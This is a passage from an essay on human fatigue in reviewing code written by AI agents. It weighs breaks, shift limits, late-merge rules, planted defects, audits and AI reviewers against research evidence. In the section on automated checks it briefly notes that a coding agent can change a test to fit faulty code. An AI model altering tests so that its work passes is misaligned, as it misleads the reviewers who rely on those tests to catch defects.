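| Memorised letters | 0.859 | 0.882 |
| Watched for a particular letter | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| Memorised positions | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Carried on with the ovals | 0.874 | 0.831 |

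Rest brought students back to about their starting level. Only the gain from resting and the loss from carrying on were statistically clear. In the smaller experiment, with 266 students, those who switched to watching for letters got worse almost as much as those who carried on.

Helton and Russell argue that these results favour depletion over boredom, since a countdown offers little stimulation. They had predicted that memorising letters would help more than the other two tasks because that task had least in common with watching ovals. They put the chance of guessing the full order correctly at 2 in 120. This figure overstates the success of their prediction, because most people would expect rest to come first and continuing the oval task to come last. With those two places fixed, the letter-memory task would come second by chance one time in three.

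Prompting a second agent or opening another pull request is a weak substitute for a break. Waiting for an agent may not count as rest either. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* (Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues, 2022) does not count waiting as rest when a person has to stay alert and cannot let go of the task. Helton and Russell write that people may not rest fully if they don't know when a break will end, and an operator rarely knows whether an agent will need 40 seconds or ten minutes.

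Short breaks also helped in other experiments, but the details remain unsettled. Martin and colleagues found that performance largely recovered after one-minute breaks, which they think reduced mind-wandering. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, rest and exercise restored vigilance about equally. However, breaks do not eliminate the decline. In *Sustaining student concentration*, a classroom study of very short breaks, attention fell during the seminar in every group.

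All this evidence comes from short tasks. Helton and Russell's students worked for about seven minutes, and a typical break experiment uses a test of 20 to 40 minutes. Such results can't establish how long a developer should rest after three hours of review. Schumann and colleagues also note that people need time to get back into a task after a very long break. A reviewer who has to remember how a dozen files fit together could need a lot of time.

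A limit on sitting length makes people take a break after a fixed time, such as the 60 minutes that review guides recommend on thin evidence. In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) suggest that review tools cap the number of reviews and remind reviewers to stop when a review takes too long. Their prototypes don't include these limits, but have other features, such as guiding reviewers through the author's explanations of a change. Eight people tested the prototypes for usability, and the tests didn't measure fatigue or missed defects. A reminder could also backfire, because a review may take long when the code is difficult. Reviewers who stop need to finish the review later instead of approving code they haven't read.

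### Daily caps on work with agents

According to an O'Reilly commentary, Yegge recommends programming with agents for no more than four or five hours a day, but the commentary gives no data for the figure. In *Compressed Cognition*, the software developer Adam Tornhill reports needing a break after a couple of hours. He argues that agents squeeze decisions that used to be spread over days into one session, and he advises people to stop earlier than they think they need to.

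Tornhill supports this with a study of judges, who made fewer favourable rulings as a session went on and more again after a break. He treats the drop as a sign of worse decisions, but a favourable ruling is not necessarily a better one. The result is also hard to apply to code review, because if tired people choose whatever is easiest, a judge might refuse a request while a reviewer approves a change.

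Research on long days does not point to a particular limit on working hours. Schumann and colleagues describe early experiments in which people did mental arithmetic for four to eight hours. Performance declined after 30 to 60 minutes and then levelled off, with no sudden drop at the fourth or fifth hour. However, Maki, Fink and Weaver (2022), in *Sleep, time, and space*, cite a simulated space mission in which 16 volunteers did worse on the psychomotor vigilance task at the end of the working day than at the beginning. The volunteers were allowed only five hours of sleep on weekday nights, so this may not hold for rested people.

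A daily time cap could still protect sleep by making people stop earlier. But it doesn't limit the amount of code, and an operator with an hour left may rush through whatever remains.

### What happened when hospitals shortened shifts

Hospitals have tested shift limits for people who make complicated decisions. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) report one such test, the ROSTERS trial, in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*. Each of six American pediatric intensive care units spent eight months on a schedule that included shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with no shift over 16 hours. The researchers randomly chose which schedule came first within each pair of units.

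Observers followed the resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) for 72,102 hours. Two other doctors judged each suspected error without knowing which schedule was in force.

| Average | Long shifts | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of sleep a week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Days with under four hours of sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Serious errors by residents per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |

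Residents slept more and did better on tests of alertness, yet they made serious errors more often. After adjusting for the hospital and the period, the researchers estimated the increase at 53%. Errors rose in three units, did not clearly change in two, and fell in one. The unit that improved had started with the fewest patients per resident, and the three that got worse had started with the most.

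Workload is therefore a strong suspect. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers added a fourth doctor when it shortened shifts, so the load stayed constant. In that trial, doctors made 36% more serious errors on the long schedule. (Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* describes this as 36% fewer errors on the short one, but the correct reduction is about 26%.)

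The evidence that workload caused the extra errors is not conclusive, though. When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for patients per resident, their estimates ranged from 46% fewer errors on the shorter shifts to 32% more, depending on how they entered workload into the model. Errors across the whole unit also rose, from 131.5 to 181.3 per 1,000 patient-days. Subtracting the residents' errors shows that errors by other staff rose from about 53 to 84, which the residents' workload does not directly explain. Residents also handed over more patients each evening, but this happened in all six units and only three got worse.

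Other medical evidence is mixed. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, a set of French recommendations for intensive care, cites a trial of 12-, 16- and 24-hour shifts that found no difference in harm to patients. Its advice to work at most four night shifts a month rests on expert opinion and aims to prevent burnout. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, a review for Japanese hospitals, finds too little evidence to say that hour limits make care safer.

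A team that limits review hours without reducing the amount of code to review could repeat the hospitals' mistake. Suppose a reviewer reads 2,400 lines in eight hours, or 300 an hour. If the team caps review at five hours a day and the agents produce as much as before, the reviewer has to read 480 lines an hour to keep up. The reviewer would be less tired but would have less time for each line.

Most code can wait, unlike patients, so a team can combine the cap with a limit on how many agent changes may be open at once. Agents then have to stop when the queue is full. Without that limit, the team needs more reviewers, as the earlier hospital trial needed another doctor.

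### Late merges and next-day review

Sleep loss calls for a different rule, one that keeps tired people from making the final decision. A team could set its server to refuse merges to sensitive code, such as login or payments, between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Someone who was not in the session would then review the change the next day. The server can enforce these hours much as Grazier's server stops agents from merging.

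Sleep experiments and the higher share of buggy commits after midnight support delaying merges only indirectly, since neither shows that a delay prevents defects. Short sleep was also associated with errors in *Multivariate analysis of the impact of sleep and working hours*, a survey of 661 medical residents. Those who slept less than six hours on working days had 1.66 times the odds of reporting a medical error, but this is only a correlation between self-reports.

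Having a second reviewer matters as much as delaying the decision. An operator who has slept too little for several nights may still be impaired the next morning, so postponing their own decision achieves little. A colleague who reviews in the morning may also be short of sleep. Maki and colleagues cite a study in which pilots slept 5.7 hours before early flights and 6.8 hours before later ones.

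A team might instead bar people from approving risky changes after a short night, but it would need to know how long they had slept. Pilots in the same study overestimated their sleep in their diaries. Detecting tiredness automatically is also difficult. Kayser and colleagues point out that people blink more often when they are tired, but also when a task is less demanding, so a team couldn't use a camera's blink counts alone to distinguish tiredness from an easier task.

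A weakness of next-day review is that the new reviewer did not see the prompts or the failed attempts. Osmani suggests having the agent record its goal and the options it rejected. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 26% of respondents named information about the author's intent as one of the two most helpful strategies they had used or seen.

Urgent repairs also need an exception. A rule that blocks the fix for a failing payment system until morning would cause more harm than it prevents. If the exception requires approval from a second person who is awake and on duty, a tired operator can't grant it to themselves.

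### Smaller changes and fewer agents

When reviewers have too much code to read, the team has to reduce the amount or find more reviewers. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) describes seven studies of factory inspection in which speed was a major influence on accuracy, whatever the product. The paper uses this trade-off between speed and accuracy to calculate how many inspectors a factory needs. A software team could similarly set a reading speed first, then calculate how many agent-written changes it can accept for review.

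Small changes make each review more manageable. Osmani advises telling agents to produce small commits and rejecting changes submitted without a stated purpose, test results and proof that someone ran the code. Newman and colleagues found that 18% of respondents had used or seen a block on very large or complex pull requests. But splitting a 2,000-line change into ten pull requests doesn't reduce the total amount of code to read, and it can separate two pieces of code that are wrong only in combination.

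The most popular strategy in that survey was for authors to check their own changes before sending them to a reviewer, which 27% of respondents placed in their top two. This saves the reviewer work but adds to the operator's, often at the end of a session when the operator is most tired. The self-check would fit better at the start of the next day.

The survey's ranking also favours common strategies, since respondents chose from those they had encountered. Only 12% had encountered review training or knowledge-sharing sessions, but 10% of all respondents placed these in their top two, so most people who had tried them must have found them useful. Newman and colleagues stress that these are opinions about what helps, and nobody checked whether any of the strategies reduced missed defects.

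An operator can also run fewer agents. Tornhill keeps to one long-running maintenance task and one task that gets full attention. The single-failure experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman supports limiting competing work, but it doesn't establish how many agents are safe to run. Osmani describes a developer, Kun Chen, who runs 20 to 30 agents at once and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Chen does this by writing detailed plans and leaving most of the checking to an automated gate, so his example isn't evidence that people can read the output of 30 agents.

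When there is still too much to read, reviewers can start with what matters most. Experiments on file order suggest that reviewers may be more likely to catch defects in files listed early, so a tool could list files by risk instead of alphabetically. Nobody appears to have compared the two orders directly. Sorting by risk would not give reviewers more attention to spend, and if the tool ranked a dangerous file last, they might be more likely to miss its defects than under alphabetical order.

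Teams can also match review effort to the risk of a whole change. Osmani would give a configuration change an automatic style check and a glance, but would send a payments change through tests, two AI reviewers, a security check and a person responsible for that system. This saves effort safely only if changes are classified reliably, because a configuration change that looks harmless can switch off a security control.

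### Rotation and audits

Rest and smaller queues may do little about habituation. Rotation is meant to counter it by changing what people see. According to Right Attitudes' *Mix it Up; or, How to Beat Vigilance Decrement* (2020), American airport screeners move between X-ray screening, bag searches, document checks and pat-downs during a shift. The post gives no figures on how much this helps.

A software team could move reviewers between projects, or have them alternate between agent-written and human-written code. Reviewers who change projects may know the new code less well, and familiarity seemed to help the Chromium OS reviewers catch security defects. Moving them could therefore cause them to miss more defects than it helps them catch. Alternating between agent-written and human-written code within a familiar project may be safer.

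An audit is more direct. When someone has approved many agent changes in a row, a colleague rereads some of them to check whether they deserved approval. The streak alone proves little, since a careful reviewer who rightly approves 90% of changes still has a 12% chance of approving the next 20 in a row.

An audit of approved changes needs a larger sample than most teams would expect. If 4.5% of one reviewer's approvals are defective, in line with the rate of later fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, a sample of 20 has a 40% chance of containing no defective changes. The auditor would have to reread 66 approvals to have a 95% chance of including at least one defective change, and might then overlook it. Audits are therefore more useful for checking a whole team over several months than for judging one person after a bad week.

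### Planted defects with feedback

Planting defects can help a team learn more from fewer changes. A tool inserts a known fault into a copy of a change, records whether the reviewer flags it, reveals the answer, and removes the fault before anything is merged. Airport security agencies use a similar method, in which software inserts false threat images into X-rays of real bags.

Besides measuring review, the method may improve it. Defects become less rare, so reviewers have more reason to expect one, and they learn what they missed while they still remember the code. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* followed glass inspectors for ten months. Twelve weeks in, they began to get faster feedback on their performance, and the percentage of faults they missed fell by half. Their sensitivity improved, so the drop did not come only from rejecting more glass. Because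 the study compared earlier and later periods, other changes at the factory may have contributed.

Planted defects also allow an estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted defects (70%) and 21 real ones. If real defects are just as hard to find, the code probably had about 30, of which about nine remain. With only 20 planted defects, though, the reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Comparing detection rates in the first and fifth hours of a session would take far more planted defects, probably pooled from many reviewers.

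Researchers have planted defects in several code review experiments, but there appears to be no published trial of planting them as a routine safeguard. Reviewers might learn to recognise the artificial faults and relax once they have found one. Someone has to count false alarms, or reviewers could score well by objecting to everything. A planted defect will also reach the product if the step for removing it fails.

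In *We should be more tired than the model*, Boykis recommends that individuals deliberately slow down their work with agents, for example by spending 20 minutes on a problem before starting an agent, or by discussing the agent's proposal with another person. She wants to keep her own understanding of the code, which should also make errors easier to notice. The benefits she reports come from her own experience.

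### Automated checks as a substitute for reading

Some developers think it is a mistake to protect line-by-line reading at all. Tornhill's advice is "Don't review details, verify them". He accepts that developers can no longer know every line, and argues that they should get their confidence from automation and safeguards instead of manual inspection. He means tests, including ones that run the whole program as a user would, and static analysis, which checks code for known problems without running it.

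Osmani reaches a similar view because he thinks the volume of code makes it unrealistic for a human to read every line. He would have people sample and audit the system, concentrate on the most dangerous changes, and still decide whether a change is worth making. Some companies have gone further, and Newman and colleagues quote an instruction from StrongDM, which builds software with agents, that humans must not review its code. But the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request.

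Reviewer fatigue is a strong reason to automate checks. A test gives the same result regardless of the time of day or how many changes have already been reviewed, and no other safeguard depends as little on the reviewer's condition.

But someone still has to judge the tests. An agent that gets a requirement wrong, as in the example of the unpaid orders, will probably build the same mistake into its tests. It can also change a test to fit faulty code, which is why Osmani advises people to read changes to tests more carefully than the code. Reviewers then have less text to read closely, but they still need to be alert.

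AI reviewers can examine both code and tests, though they may miss the same problems as the model that wrote them. Osmani recommends using reviewers that differ from one another. He cites an engineer who ran four AI tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places flagged, 93.4% were each flagged by only one tool, which Osmani sees as evidence that the tools complement each other. But on average each tool flagged only a little over a quarter of those places, so either each one missed most of the problems or many of the places were not problems.

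Osmani also reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings from the company's AI reviewer as incorrect. That suggests few false alarms, but the figure does not cover defects the reviewer missed.

### People working with AI reviewers

In practice, most teams combine AI reviewers with human ones. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied in 2026, 82% of respondents had used AI for review. These respondents found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume of pull requests than non-users did. The researchers think this is because busy reviewers are more likely to turn to AI, and the interviews support this explanation.

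AI comments also add to the reading. Fifty-three percent of respondents said the comments were too long or complex at least half the time, and 39% said there were too many. One interviewee had seen authors introduce problems by following a comment that sounded plausible but made no sense.

Complacency is the larger danger, because a good AI reviewer could make people less watchful, as consistently reliable automation did in the flight simulations. Among respondents, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% reported that AI missed important issues at least half the time. The researchers collected useful strategies for the other main difficulties with AI review but none for overreliance.

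Suppose a rested reviewer catches 80% of defects and an AI reviewer catches half of those the person misses. Together they catch 90%. If the person relaxes because the AI is there and catches only 60%, the total falls to 80%, the same as the rested reviewer working alone. If the AI also tends to miss the same defects as the person, the total falls below 80%.

The survey measured opinions, so it cannot show which of these outcomes is closer to what actually happens. An experiment could have people review code with planted defects, with and without AI review comments, after one hour of work and after five. The AI comments would have to miss some of the defects, to test whether people still look for defects themselves.

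### Who can impose each safeguard

The table lists who is in a position to introduce each measure and how far anyone has tested it on code review.

| Safeguard | Who can impose it | Evidence from code review |
|---|---|---|
| Planned breaks, limits on a sitting | Individual; toolmaker through reminders | Untested; breaks help in monitoring tasks |
| Daily cap on agent work | Individual or team; toolmaker through usage limits | Untested |
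| No late merging of risky changes | Team | Untested |
| Next-day review by someone else | Team | Untested |
| Small changes | Individual or team | Project records and opinion, no controlled test of missed defects |
| Fewer parallel agents | Individual; toolmaker through limits | Weak survey correlations |
| Riskiest files first | Toolmaker | Position tested in one experiment, risk order untested |
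| Rotation, audits of approval streaks | Team | Untested |
| Planted defects with feedback | Team or toolmaker | Feedback partly tested in one small experiment |
| Tests, static analysis, AI reviewers | Team or toolmaker | In wide use; effect on human detection not established |

Measures that depend on the individual are the easiest to start and to abandon. They require a tired person to notice their own tiredness, which people do badly after several short nights, and to stop when the next result is 45 seconds away. A team can avoid relying on that person's judgment by setting rules in advance and having the server enforce them.

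Team rules compete with output targets, however, because a reviewer who postpones a late-night review until morning may look less productive. In the study by Newman and colleagues, one interviewee described having to merge three pull requests a week, and only 27% of respondents had seen their organisation encourage or reward review.

Toolmakers could target safeguards most precisely, because their software already records when a person sends each prompt. They could remind people to stop after several hours, or require a second approval for changes made late in a session. But they also earn money from use. Letting unused tokens carry over to the next period would give people one less reason to keep working, without restricting their hours.
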